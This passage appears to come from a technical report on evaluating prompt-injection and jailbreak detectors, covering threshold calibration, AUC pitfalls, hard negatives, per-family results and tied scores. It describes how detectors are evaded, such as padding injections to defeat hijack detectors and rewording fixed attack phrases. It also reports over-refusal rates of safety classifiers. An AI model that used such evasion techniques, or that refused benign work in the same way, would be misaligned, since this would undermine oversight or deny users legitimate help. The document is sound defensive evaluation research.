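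Thresholds were set for a 5% false-positive rate using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. For MTK, the detector based on reference prompts, the rate stayed close to 5% on other Dolly prompts. On 500 benign ToxicChat prompts written by real users, it ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the chat model. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could push the rate to about 9%, but most of the detectors tested, including MTK, exceeded 9% on ToxicChat.

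On WildChat, another collection of real users' prompts, the Dolly thresholds produced false-positive rates above 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and chat model. One of those 19 rates was only 5.2%, but several were above 20%.

When the researchers set MTK's threshold on equally small samples from ToxicChat, the false-positive rate was lower than with Dolly, so the size of the calibration set wasn't the cause. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak changed little. MTK and the linear probe had seen other Dolly prompts as benign reference data, which may have lowered Dolly's scores. That can't be the whole explanation, because a detector based only on perplexity also went over the limit on both collections with every chat model.

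Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the false-positive rate back to around 5% or below, but detectors such as the linear probe then caught fewer attacks. The detection rates are averages over twelve attack families.

| Chat model | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught | FPR on ToxicChat, ToxicChat threshold | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
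| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 3.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 2.8% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | about 5% | 40.3% |

The probe and its ROC curve on these prompts are the same in both cases. With the threshold set on Dolly, a paper could truthfully report a false-positive rate of about 5% on Dolly and a detection rate of 95% for Llama-2. Users would never get both rates, because at that threshold the detector flags about one in five of their benign prompts.

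Thresholds transferred more reliably between ToxicChat and WildChat, though still not exactly. Both contain real users' chatbot prompts, so an operator without its own traffic would do better to start with prompts like these than with a curated set. But there is little reason to expect a threshold set on chatbot prompts to suit emails or tool outputs.

### Thresholds tuned on the test set

Some evaluations avoid the transfer problem by choosing a new threshold for each test set. For example, benign texts in one set might score up to 0.3 and attacks from 0.4 to 0.7, while in another set benign texts score up to 0.7 and attacks start at 0.8. With a threshold of 0.35 for the first set and 0.75 for the second, the detector makes no mistakes. But an operator has to use one threshold for a mixture of such texts. At 0.75 the detector misses every attack like those in the first set, and at 0.35 it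 may flag many benign texts like those in the second.

Goehausen and Sousa criticize this practice and use a single threshold for their main results. Their comparisons with rivals show how much re-tuning can change the results. On BIPIA, their detector had an F1 of 80.2% at the common threshold, 7.8 percentage points behind the best rival. When they re-tuned the threshold to match that rival's false-positive rate of 0.0%, their detector's F1 rose to 91.9%, 3.9 points ahead. Presumably a lower threshold caught more attacks without flagging any benign texts. The BIPIA sample had only 125 texts.

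Comparing two detectors at the same false-positive rate is a fair way to see which ranks the texts better. But Goehausen and Sousa chose the re-tuned threshold on the same texts they used to score it, which they acknowledge is "double-dipping" and slightly inflates the result. Their table also favours their product because, for rivals other than Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, it includes a re-tuned result only where re-tuning improves their product's score.

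Readers can't make even this kind of comparison if a developer doesn't disclose the operating point. On one benchmark of agent actions, Lakera Guard had a false-positive rate of 29.5%, even though its F1 was 80.9%. Goehausen and Sousa found that the false-positive rate was the least often published of the measures they collected for competing detectors.

Lakera advertises a false-positive rate of 0.1% to 0.2%. This rate reportedly comes from an internal benchmark, with the detector calibrated for each customer. Calibrating on a customer's own traffic is sensible, but the resulting rate doesn't apply to a new customer who hasn't done so.

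### What deployed classifiers flag

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published several figures from real traffic. Its Constitutional Classifiers are trained on examples generated from written rules about what content is permitted and forbidden. They block answers about subjects such as chemical weapons, including answers obtained through jailbreaks, so a typical false positive is a harmless chemistry question.

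*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a first prototype, designed to resist attacks above almost all else, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. An improved version had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on the same service. A third set of classifiers, for chemical weapons only, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations.

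That increase amounts to about 19 conversations, and Anthropic's post about the research, *Constitutional Classifiers*, notes that it wasn't statistically significant. The increase was larger for chemistry questions. Sharma and colleagues chose thresholds that maximized the share of jailbreaks caught while limiting false positives on public prompts. The limits were an increase of 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations, a rate of 5% on single WildChat prompts, and an increase of 5 percentage points on OR-Bench, a set of difficult benign prompts.

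*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later two-stage system. A probe that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of the total, to a classifier that uses more. The probe's threshold can be loose because its flags don't block anything by themselves. In a trial on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, the complete system flagged 0.05% of queries.

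Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with the 0.38% from 2025, but the apparent reduction of almost 90% compares two different measures. The earlier figure was an increase in refused conversations, from classifiers with different rules, and the new one is a share of queries. Their own version of the older design refused 0.073% of production queries. The new system refused about a third fewer than that version, was harder to jailbreak, and needed much less compute.

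That older design and the single-classifier system that followed it had thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public set of prompts from real users. On production traffic, they refused 0.073% and 0.038%, respectively. Both rates were below the target, unlike those from the Dolly thresholds.

The share of traffic flagged can differ from the false-positive rate because some flagged queries may be real attacks. But when attacks are rare, the false-positive rate can't be much higher than the share flagged. Even when the average is 0.05%, the rate can be much higher for particular users, such as chemists.

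Anthropic's more recent Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has broader classifiers that also cover biology and cybersecurity. When they fire, a less capable model answers instead. At launch, Anthropic said it had deliberately tuned them to be cautious and that they would sometimes catch benign requests. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*, the company said it did this because misuse in biology "could potentially be catastrophic."

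IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the company expected fewer than 5% of sessions to trigger this fallback. It also describes an immunologist's complaint that ordinary cancer terminology triggered it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions. Neither figure is comparable with the 0.05% above, because a session can contain many queries and exam questions contain far more advanced science than everyday chats.

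| Classifiers | Figure | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | About 44% refused | Claude.ai |
| Improved version, 2025 | About 1.74% false positives | Claude.ai |
| Chemical weapons only, 2025 | 0.38 points more refusals | 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations |
| Two-stage system, 2026 | 0.05% flagged | Claude Sonnet 4.5 queries, December 2025 |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Under 5% of sessions | Anthropic's claim at launch |
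| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | 9% refused | Humanity's Last Exam questions |

Anthropic has since loosened these safeguards. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests across its products. A biologist can't work out from that reduction alone how often the classifiers still fire.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1. Part of the drop comes from a policy change rather than better detection, because the model is now allowed to help users find software vulnerabilities, including with some requests that the old classifiers were meant to block.

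## Does one AUC hold for every attack and every kind of benign text?

An AUC from a mixed test set is an average over the kinds of text in it, so it can be close to 1 even if the detector barely separates attacks from some kinds of benign text. Suppose 90% of the benign texts are easy and score below every attack. The other 10% are hard negatives, benign texts that resemble attacks, and a random attack outscores a random hard negative only 60% of the time. The AUC is then 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. On a security forum where most posts are hard negatives, the same detector's AUC would be much closer to 0.6.

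### The AUC of a mixture

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, give the general formula. For attack families *a* and benign sources *b*, it is:

AUC = sum over all *a* and *b* of (share of attacks from *a*) × (share of benign texts from *b*) × AUC(a, b)

AUC(a, b) is the chance that a random attack from family *a* scores higher than a random benign text from source *b*. The formula holds because each pair of an attack and a benign text belongs to exactly one combination of family and source. In the ten-text example, the attacks have an AUC of 0.25 against the question quoting an injection and 0.90 against the other five benign texts. Weighting these by 1/6 and 5/6 gives the overall AUC of 0.792.

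Unlike prevalence, the mix of texts within each class affects the AUC. In the opening example, the AUC would be 0.996 if hard negatives made up 1% of the benign texts and 0.80 if they made up half.

Hard negatives hurt performance even more at a strict threshold. In the opening example, every false alarm at a 1% false-positive rate is a hard negative, so the detector flags 10% of the hard negatives. If their scores and the attacks' scores follow the normal model used earlier, the detector catches only about 18% of attacks. Applying that model directly to the overall AUC of 0.96 would give a predicted detection rate of 56%. A small group of hard negatives could produce a shortfall like the one in Meta's results for Prompt Guard 1.

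Mixing sources can also make a detector look better than it is. Suppose a detector scores every tool output above every email, and within each group its scores are random. If 90% of the attacks are in tool outputs and 90% of the benign texts are emails, the four AUCs are:

| | Benign tool outputs (10% of benign texts) | Benign emails (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in tool outputs (90% of attacks) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
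| Attacks in emails (10%) | 0.0 | 0.5 |

The overall AUC is 0.09 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 1.0 + 0.01 × 0.0 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.90, even though the detector can't recognize an attack in either kind of text. Test sets that take their attacks from one dataset and their benign texts from another can inflate the AUC in this way.

Separate AUCs for each source would reveal this detector's weakness, but they can miss problems that arise when one threshold covers several sources. Kallus and Zhou examined a score for predicting whether defendants would reoffend. Its AUC was similar among Black defendants (0.737) and white defendants (0.701). But when a Black defendant who didn't reoffend was compared with a white defendant who reoffended violently, the score ranked the Black defendant as safer only 60.4% of the time. When the races were swapped, it ranked the white defendant as safer 81.3% of the time. A detector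 that scores all emails higher than all chat messages would have a similar problem, even if it ranked the texts within each group well.

Unless a detector's overall AUC is a perfect 1, it may perform poorly on some parts of the test set. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a study of medical prediction models, notes that an overall AUC of 1 requires an AUC of 1 for every combination of groups.

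### Benign prompts with trigger words

NotInject, the test set from *InjecGuard*, consists entirely of hard negatives. The researchers looked for words that ranked much higher by frequency in a collection of injections than in a collection of ordinary prompts. A language model and three human raters narrowed the list. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 113 harmless sentences containing one of these trigger words, 113 with two and 113 with three, and people checked the results.

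The test set contains no attacks, so it gives a false-positive rate at a threshold but not an AUC. The table therefore also shows the share of attacks that each detector caught in other datasets:

| Detector | NotInject prompts flagged | Other benign texts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
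| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |

Llama Guard 3, a general safety classifier from Meta, raised the fewest false alarms on NotInject but missed most attacks. More recent classifiers also raise few false alarms. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Qwen3Guard flagged four of the 113 NotInject prompts with three trigger words, and Llama Guard 4 flagged three.

The result for InjecGuard, the paper's own detector, comes from an extra training step. The researchers fed every token in the model's vocabulary to a first version of the detector, one at a time, and noted which ones it classified as attacks. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 benign sentences using these tokens and retrained the detector with the sentences included. This cut the share of NotInject prompts flagged from 35.7% to 12.7% without reducing the share of attacks caught.

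The paper emphasizes that this method needs no dataset of hard negatives. But the same model wrote both the new training sentences and the test sentences, using the same procedure, so the test is weak evidence of how well the detector handles hard negatives written by people. InjecGuard also flagged slightly more of the other benign texts than of the NotInject prompts, which suggests its training worked best on sentences like those in NotInject.

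*PIDS-Bench* tested this more directly by comparing curated hard negatives with security-related prompts from public datasets. Training on additional hard negatives almost eliminated false alarms on the curated prompts but left many on the public ones, and adding more of the same kind didn't help. One detector had an F1 above 98% on the ordinary test set yet flagged about a third of the public prompts. At an F1 of 95%, the lowest false-positive rates that the three detectors trained in the study could reach on these prompts averaged between 23% and 28%. These prompts are deliberately difficult, so the rates aren't estimates for everyday traffic. The study didn't test whether training on prompts like the public ones would solve the problem.

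The subject of a text can affect either error rate. In the same study, a detector based on DistilBERT caught only 43.5% of attacks in prompts about code, but nearly all attacks in prompts on other subjects. A simpler model based on word frequencies caught its usual share of attacks in legal texts but flagged 25.2% of the benign legal texts.

### Results by jailbreak family

A detector can also do well on one attack family and poorly on another. Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that use a chat model's internal signals. They ran each detector with four chat models on twelve jailbreak families. The table shows MTK's results on four of the families, with thresholds meant to flag 5% of real users' benign prompts. Each cell gives the AUC, then the share of attacks caught.

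| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA, template with a suffix | 0.942, 11.4% | 0.918, 0.2% | 0.981, 100% | 0.850, 2.6% |
| Zulu, translated requests | 0.902, 3.4% | 0.975, 75.2% | 0.958, 68.8% | 0.866, 10.8% |
| AutoDAN, evolved templates | 0.969, 93.6% | 0.984, 95.6% | 0.925, 10.8% | 0.961, 74.4% |
| DrAttack, requests split into parts | 0.922, 58.4% | 0.960, 86.2% | 0.928, 12.4% | 0.957, 78.8% |
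| Mean of all twelve families | 0.935, 57.0% | 0.962, 74.2% | 0.943, 60.8% | 0.912, 55.4% |

On Mistral, MTK caught every SAA prompt but only about one in nine AutoDAN prompts. On Llama-2, the pattern was nearly reversed. Yet all the AUCs for these two attack families on these two models are at least 0.92.

Such gaps weren't limited to MTK. Of the 16 combinations of detector and chat model, 11 had at least one family of 50 or more prompts with an AUC of at least 0.85 but a true-positive rate below 20%. Without SAA, nine combinations still had such a family, and eight of those nine included Zulu. At thresholds meant to flag 1% of benign prompts, none of these detectors had a mean true-positive rate above the linear probe's 41.6% on Llama-3.

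The mean also depends on how the evaluator weights the families. Tehabsim and colleagues give each family the same weight, whether it has 500 prompts or 19. By this measure, MTK catches 57.0% of attacks on Llama-2, but only 51% of the individual prompts. Neither figure predicts what it would catch in use, because attackers can choose their method, and once they learn that Zulu translations get through, they have little reason to use anything else. The lowest true-positive rate among the families is therefore at least as important as the mean.

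Choosing detectors by their mean AUC can also discard a useful one. The perplexity baseline, which flags improbable wording, had a mean AUC of only 0.574 on Llama-2. But at the 1% setting it caught every SAA prompt, presumably because the suffixes look like gibberish, while MTK caught none. The baseline also caught every SAA prompt with Llama-3 and Mistral, but only 25.2% with Vicuna. An operator could flag a prompt if either detector flags it, but the combined false-positive rate could be as high as the sum of the two detectors' rates.

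### Changing only the reference prompts

MTK's results on a family also depend on which 1,600 reference prompts it uses. Tehabsim and colleagues drew new random sets of these prompts while keeping the test prompts and the outlier-detection algorithm's random settings fixed. On Mistral, the share of SAA prompts caught at the 5% setting ranged from 0% to 100%.

The 100% in the table above comes from the random seed that MTK's developers chose for Mistral. Across 50 seeds, which also changed the test prompts and the algorithm's random settings, the median was 30.3%. The developers' seeds had the highest mean AUC among the runs for three of the chat models and the second highest for Llama-2. Tehabsim and colleagues don't suggest a reason. A result from one seed doesn't show what another developer would get with new reference prompts.

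They also replaced 200 of the 800 malicious reference prompts with ones resembling SAA, then reset the threshold. None of the new reference prompts appeared in the test. The table gives averages over three reference sets.

| Chat model | SAA caught before | SAA caught after | Other families before | Other families after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
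| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |

Replacing the same 200 prompts with ordinary malicious ones left SAA detection at 0.2% on Llama-3 and 0.9% on Vicuna, so the improvement on those two models came from the resemblance to SAA. But detection of the other attack families fell on every model, and SAA detection also fell on Mistral. MTK flags prompts whose pattern of nearby references differs from that of benign prompts, so adding examples of an attack doesn't necessarily raise that attack's score.

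### Fifteen detectors on agents' tool outputs

Liu tested fifteen detectors released between 2023 and 2026 on AgentDojo, τ-bench and BIPIA to see whether a detector that does well on one benchmark of indirect injections also does well on another.

AgentDojo and τ-bench include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model and recorded the outputs, all of which are benign because nobody has tampered with the data. For AgentDojo, Liu then planted attacks wherever the benchmark allows them, ran the same calls again, and labeled an output as injected if it differed from its clean version. τ-bench has no built-in attacks, so Liu added instructions from InjecAgent, another benchmark, to product names, which an outside seller could plausibly write.

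Comparing outputs this way avoids an easy labeling mistake. Liu first searched the outputs for each attack's exact text. But AgentDojo rewraps long text when it formats an output, so the search missed every output with one of the attack templates and labeled them all benign. A detector that correctly flagged them would have appeared to raise false alarms.

The table shows the share of injected texts that eight of the detectors caught at a false-positive rate of 1%. Liu set each threshold on the same benign texts used in the test, which favours the detectors.

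| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard ranked first of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA, with an AUC of 0.99, but thirteenth on AgentDojo, with an AUC of 0.83. ProtectAI v2's AUC was 0.32 on BIPIA and 0.82 on AgentDojo. Since AUC doesn't depend on a single threshold, these differences mean that each detector ranked attacks above benign texts more reliably on one dataset than on the other. The larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% of jailbreaks in Meta's own test, but between 10.4% and 69.4% of attacks here.

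Liu compared the rankings using Kendall's τ (unrelated to τ-bench), which is the share of detector pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones about 0, and reversed ones −1. When detectors were ranked by the share of injections they caught at a 1% false-positive rate, τ was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench, and 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. None of these values differs significantly from zero, but a test with only fifteen detectors could easily miss a moderate relationship.

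Rankings by false-positive rate were more consistent. At the detectors' default thresholds, Liu found a τ of 0.67 between the rankings on AgentDojo and τ-bench. A detector's rate could still differ greatly between the two benchmarks. Prismor flagged 6.5% of benign outputs on AgentDojo and 46.2% on τ-bench. False-positive rates on ordinary prose also did not predict the rates on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but it raised many false alarms on both agent benchmarks.

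The benchmarks also contain different kinds of attack. All the AgentDojo attacks are meant to make the agent take an action, such as sending money. Some BIPIA attacks are only requests for an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of those and Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, but no other detector for which Liu reports a breakdown caught more than 20%. The Qwen model that Liu prompted as a judge caught 61% of BIPIA's active code attacks but only 1% of those that change how the assistant answers the user's own question. Liu asked it about unrequested actions and tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

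### What the detectors had seen in training

To find out why PIGuard did so well on BIPIA, Liu searched PIGuard's published training data for the opening characters of BIPIA's attacks and benign texts, ignoring differences in spacing and capitals. The data contained 1,116 BIPIA inputs, which were complete emails, tables and code answers, some with attacks and some without. It also contained 31% of the clean emails used in Liu's test.

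BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. PIGuard's training data included 65 of the 75 text attacks in the training half and, as is standard, none from the test half. Liu used only the test half for the 95.1% figure. PIGuard caught 97.9% when both halves were included, so having seen the exact attacks made little difference. But attacks in the two halves come from the same generator and appear in the same kinds of text, so the high score shows how PIGuard performs on texts like those it was trained on.

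τ-bench provided a useful comparison. PIGuard's training data also included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short prompts instead of as part of tool outputs. On τ-bench, it caught 52.1% of the outputs containing these attacks and 55.8% of those containing the nine it hadn't seen. Knowing the attack text didn't help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar, though nine attacks are a small sample.

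Horizon-Labs publishes the script that assembles its training data. Liu searched the five sources in it that contain injections in documents or tool outputs and found no attacks from the benchmarks. Horizon-Labs still did best on both agent benchmarks, and Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training data.

This fits both detectors that Liu could audit, but it doesn't explain every result. Sheltron's developers say they trained it on agent inputs, yet it caught only 20.1% of injections on AgentDojo. "Agent inputs" may be too broad to predict how a detector will do on a particular agent. The searches could find only exact copies, so PIGuard and Horizon-Labs may have seen paraphrases of the benchmark attacks.

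### Surface cues

These failures likely happen because detectors learn surface cues, features that separate attacks from benign texts in one dataset but have little to do with what makes a text an attack. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) tested this by adding one word common in attacks to harmless prompts. Refusal rates rose by 40–50%, both for language models fine-tuned to resist injections and for separate detectors. Adding a comparable word that isn't typical of attacks had no such effect.

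Detectors can also respond to formatting. AgentDojo's tool outputs consist of field names followed by values. When Liu removed the field names, PIGuard's false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its true-positive rate barely changed. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of injections, so formatting explains many of its false positives but not its low detection rate at a strict threshold.

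Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors of hijacked agents on AgentDrift's synthetic sessions and tested them on recorded AgentDojo sessions. AUCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.52, no better than guessing. When they trained the same kinds of detector on AgentDojo and tested them on other AgentDojo tasks, AUCs ranged from 0.741 to 0.996.

The AUC of 0.996 is from a logistic regression on word frequencies, which had an AUC of 0.999 within AgentDrift but 0.520 when trained on AgentDrift and tested on AgentDojo. In AgentDrift's training data, the token "2026" appeared in 74.2% of benign sessions but only 4.6% of attacked ones, apparently because the two kinds of session were generated from different templates. Removing all digits hardly changed the AUC, since the templates differed in many other words. In AgentDojo, five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions and none of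 the benign ones. A rule that flags any session containing one of these phrases has an AUC of 0.998, but an attacker could avoid it by rewording the injection.

Detectors that ignored the wording relied on other cues. On AgentDrift, the logistic regression based on tools and behaviour learned to associate short tool outputs with attacks. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the injected output in each attacked session, the share of hijacks caught fell from 77.1% to 3.3% for the logistic regression and from 68.2% to zero for the recurrent neural network. They didn't check whether the longer injections would still fool an agent. Apart from this padding test, the detection results from Liu, Tehabsim and colleagues, and Abbasi and colleagues all come from fixed attacks, so detection would be lower against an attacker who adapts to the detector.

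AlignmentCheck, Meta's prompt for judging an agent's actions, reached its AUC of 0.930 on the same AgentDojo sessions without training on either benchmark. It receives only the user's request and the agent's actions, so the length and wording of tool outputs can't directly affect its judgments. Its result suggests that the trained detectors failed because they were trained on a single benchmark. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined it with that benchmark in mind. AgentDrift and AgentDojo also differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and definition of a successful hijack, and the experiment can't show which of these differences made the trained detectors fail.

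## What happens when a detector gives only a few distinct scores?

A ROC curve has one point for each distinct score, plus the corner where the detector flags nothing. If a detector gives only a few distinct scores, its curve is a few points joined by straight lines, and many attacks get the same score as benign texts. The AUC counts each of these ties as half, but an operator can't set a threshold that separates two tied texts. This mostly affects chat models that state their confidence in words, and evaluations that use a detector's yes/no labels as scores.

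### Why models repeat the same numbers

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six language models general-knowledge and maths questions and had them rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 for 68.4% of the questions, and GPT-5.2 gave 95 for 42.1%. Each model's three most common values covered 78% to 92% of its answers, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values.

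A chat model generates a confidence score like any other text, by choosing likely tokens, and round numbers are common in its training text. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that stated confidences were multiples of five, mostly from 80% to 100%, and suggested that models imitate how people talk about confidence. Dai and Wang's other tests fit this explanation. When they changed the scale to 0–73, between 71% and 83% of the stated values were still multiples of five, compared with the 20% expected if models used all values equally. Sampling the output more randomly reduced the rounding only slightly.

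These models were rating their own answers, not detecting attacks. A detector may also tend to give benign texts low scores, like the 0.1 in OpenAI's example of a harmless weather lookup. But there is no obvious reason why a model would stop favouring round numbers when asked about attacks.

### Three ways to count ties

Suppose the detector in the ten-text example could only state 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and each score moved to the nearest of these.

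| Stated confidence | Attacks | Benign texts | FPR at this threshold | TPR at this threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 1 | 17% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 3 | 100% | 100% |

Of the 24 pairs of an attack and a benign text, the attack now scores higher in 16, the benign text scores higher in two, and six are tied. The AUC depends on what the ties count for:

| Treatment of ties | Line through a tied group | Calculation | AUC |
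|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic: the attack wins | Up, then right | 22/24 | 0.917 |
| Half credit | Straight diagonal | 19/24 | 0.792 |
| Pessimistic: the benign text wins | Right, then up | 16/24 | 0.667 |

*ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* (Muschelli, 2019) takes the names "optimistic" and "pessimistic" from Tom Fawcett's 2006 introduction to ROC analysis. Fawcett recommended the average of the two, which is the half-credit value, because it is the expected result when nothing else is known about the order of the tied texts. A program that steps through tied texts one at a time could give the optimistic AUC, the pessimistic AUC, or one in between, depending on the order of the texts in the file.

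The half-credit AUC of 0.792 happens to equal that of the original scores. But the original detector caught 75% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 17%, and this one catches only 50%. AUC can therefore stay the same even when a detector loses a useful threshold.

### Thresholds between the points

To catch 75% of attacks with the three-value detector, an operator would have to flag every text at 0.9 and a random half of those at 0.5. On average, this would flag 33% of benign texts. In general, flagging a random share *q* of a tied group gives a point on the line between its two neighbours:

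FPR = FPR₁ + q × (FPR₂ − FPR₁)

TPR = TPR₁ + q × (TPR₂ − TPR₁)

Here, point 1 leaves out the tied group and point 2 includes all of it.

Muschelli objects that the straight lines give a false impression of which rates a predictor can achieve. Random flagging does achieve them, but it is a poor defence. An attack with a 50% chance of passing will get through at least once in three independent attempts 88% of the time. The operator could make the decision depend on the exact text, so that resending it doesn't help, but the attacker could then change a word.

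Ties also make it harder to set a threshold from benign texts. Suppose three of 1,000 calibration texts score 0.95, 40 score 0.9, and the rest score lower. For a 1% limit on false positives, the usual rule sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score, which is 0.9, but flagging every text that scores 0.9 or higher flags 4.3% of them. Raising the threshold slightly cuts this to 0.3%. No threshold flags exactly 1%, and moving it from 0.91 to 0.94 doesn't change which texts are flagged.

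### AUC from yes/no labels

The extreme case is a detector that gives only two scores, 1 for "attack" and 0 for "benign". Its ROC curve has a single point between the corners. An attack outscores a benign text when the detector flags the attack and passes the benign text, which happens in a share TPR × (1 − FPR) of pairs. The two tie when the detector flags both or passes both. Counting these ties as half gives:

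AUC = (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2

An AUC calculated from a detector's yes-or-no labels equals its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacks flagged and the share of benign texts passed. In the ten-text example, a threshold of 0.5 flags three of the four attacks and two of the six benign texts, so the AUC is 0.708 when calculated from the labels and 0.792 when calculated from the scores. Other thresholds give label-based values from 0.5 to 0.792, so the result depends on the threshold chosen, even though AUC is meant to summarize performance across all thresholds.

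The optimistic and pessimistic AUCs for a single point are the same as the upper and lower limits given earlier for any curve through that point. The labels at the 0.5 threshold are consistent with an AUC anywhere from 0.5 to 0.917, and 0.708 is the middle of that range. An evaluator can make this mistake by passing the labels from Meta's sample code for Prompt Guard 2 to an AUC function, which will accept them without an error. If a published AUC equals the average of the published TPR and 1 − FPR, it may have been computed from labels rather than scores.

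Muschelli warned that such AUCs can be misleading and that software packages don't all calculate them the same way. In his example, a yes/no predictor flags 50 of 85 positive cases and 32 of 84 negative ones. The AUC is 0.604 if ties get half credit and 0.364 if they get none. The packages he tested in R, Python and SAS gave 0.604, but in the statistics program Stata, one command gave 0.604 and another gave 0.364. He also constructed a four-level predictor that has three thresholds instead of one but nearly the same half-credit AUC.

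He recommends that researchers state how they handled ties, and he prefers the pessimistic version for predictors with only a few possible values. That version penalizes coarse scores, but it makes AUCs harder to interpret. A detector that flags half of all texts at random would get 0.25, and one that gives every text the same score would get 0. When there is only one threshold, publishing the true positive and false positive rates is clearer than publishing either AUC.

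### Zero recall in OpenAI's tables

An earlier version of OpenAI's documentation for its prompt-injection guardrail gives results for 1,000 synthetic traces (records of an agent's conversation and tool calls), half of them attacks. The guardrail's score is a confidence value that a language model writes in its output. Five of the six models tested caught at least 98.6% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. The table compares GPT-4.1-nano, the exception, with the default model.

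| Measure | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini (default) |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.9431 | 0.9930 |
| Precision at 80% recall | 0.982 | 1.000 |
| Precision at 90% recall | 0.845 | 1.000 |
| Precision at 95% recall | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 0.000 | 0.986 |

GPT-4.1-nano's precision at 80% recall is hard to reconcile with the last row, which suggests that the model is useless at a strict threshold. OpenAI doesn't publish the underlying counts, but they can be estimated from its rounded figures. If the model caught exactly 400 of the 500 attacks with a precision of 0.982, it would have raised 7.3 false alarms, a false-positive rate of about 1.5%.

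The number of false alarms must be a whole number, and only eight fits the table. With seven or fewer, recall would be below 80%. With nine, the detector would have caught at least 478 attacks, and its precision at 90% recall would also be 0.982, which doesn't match the table. With eight, it caught between 425 and 449 attacks, or 85% to 90% of them, at a false-positive rate of 1.6%.

A 1% limit allows five false alarms among 500 benign traces. If three fewer benign traces had reached this threshold, the table would presumably show a recall of at least 0.85 instead of 0.000. The zero probably means that no threshold with a false-positive rate of 1% or less catches any attacks, because hundreds of attacks and a few benign traces share the top scores. The other two precision figures imply false-positive rates of about 17% and 43% for the next points. Joining all these points with straight lines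 gives an AUC between 0.94 and 0.97, consistent with the reported 0.9431.

The documentation for OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* lists scikit-learn, a standard Python library, for calculating metrics, but it doesn't specify what the tool does when a limit falls between two points on the curve. The tool apparently uses only thresholds that stay within the limit, because it printed zero. If 1.6% is the first point on the curve, taking the nearest point would have given at least 0.85, and reading the value off the straight line would have given 0.53 to 0.56.

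Other software also uses zero to mean that no suitable threshold exists. TensorFlow's *tfma.metrics.RecallAtPrecision*, which finds the best recall at a required precision, returns 0.0 if the detector can't achieve that precision. A zero of this kind is correct for an operator with a firm 1% limit, but a detector that still misses every attack at 2% or 5% gets the same result.

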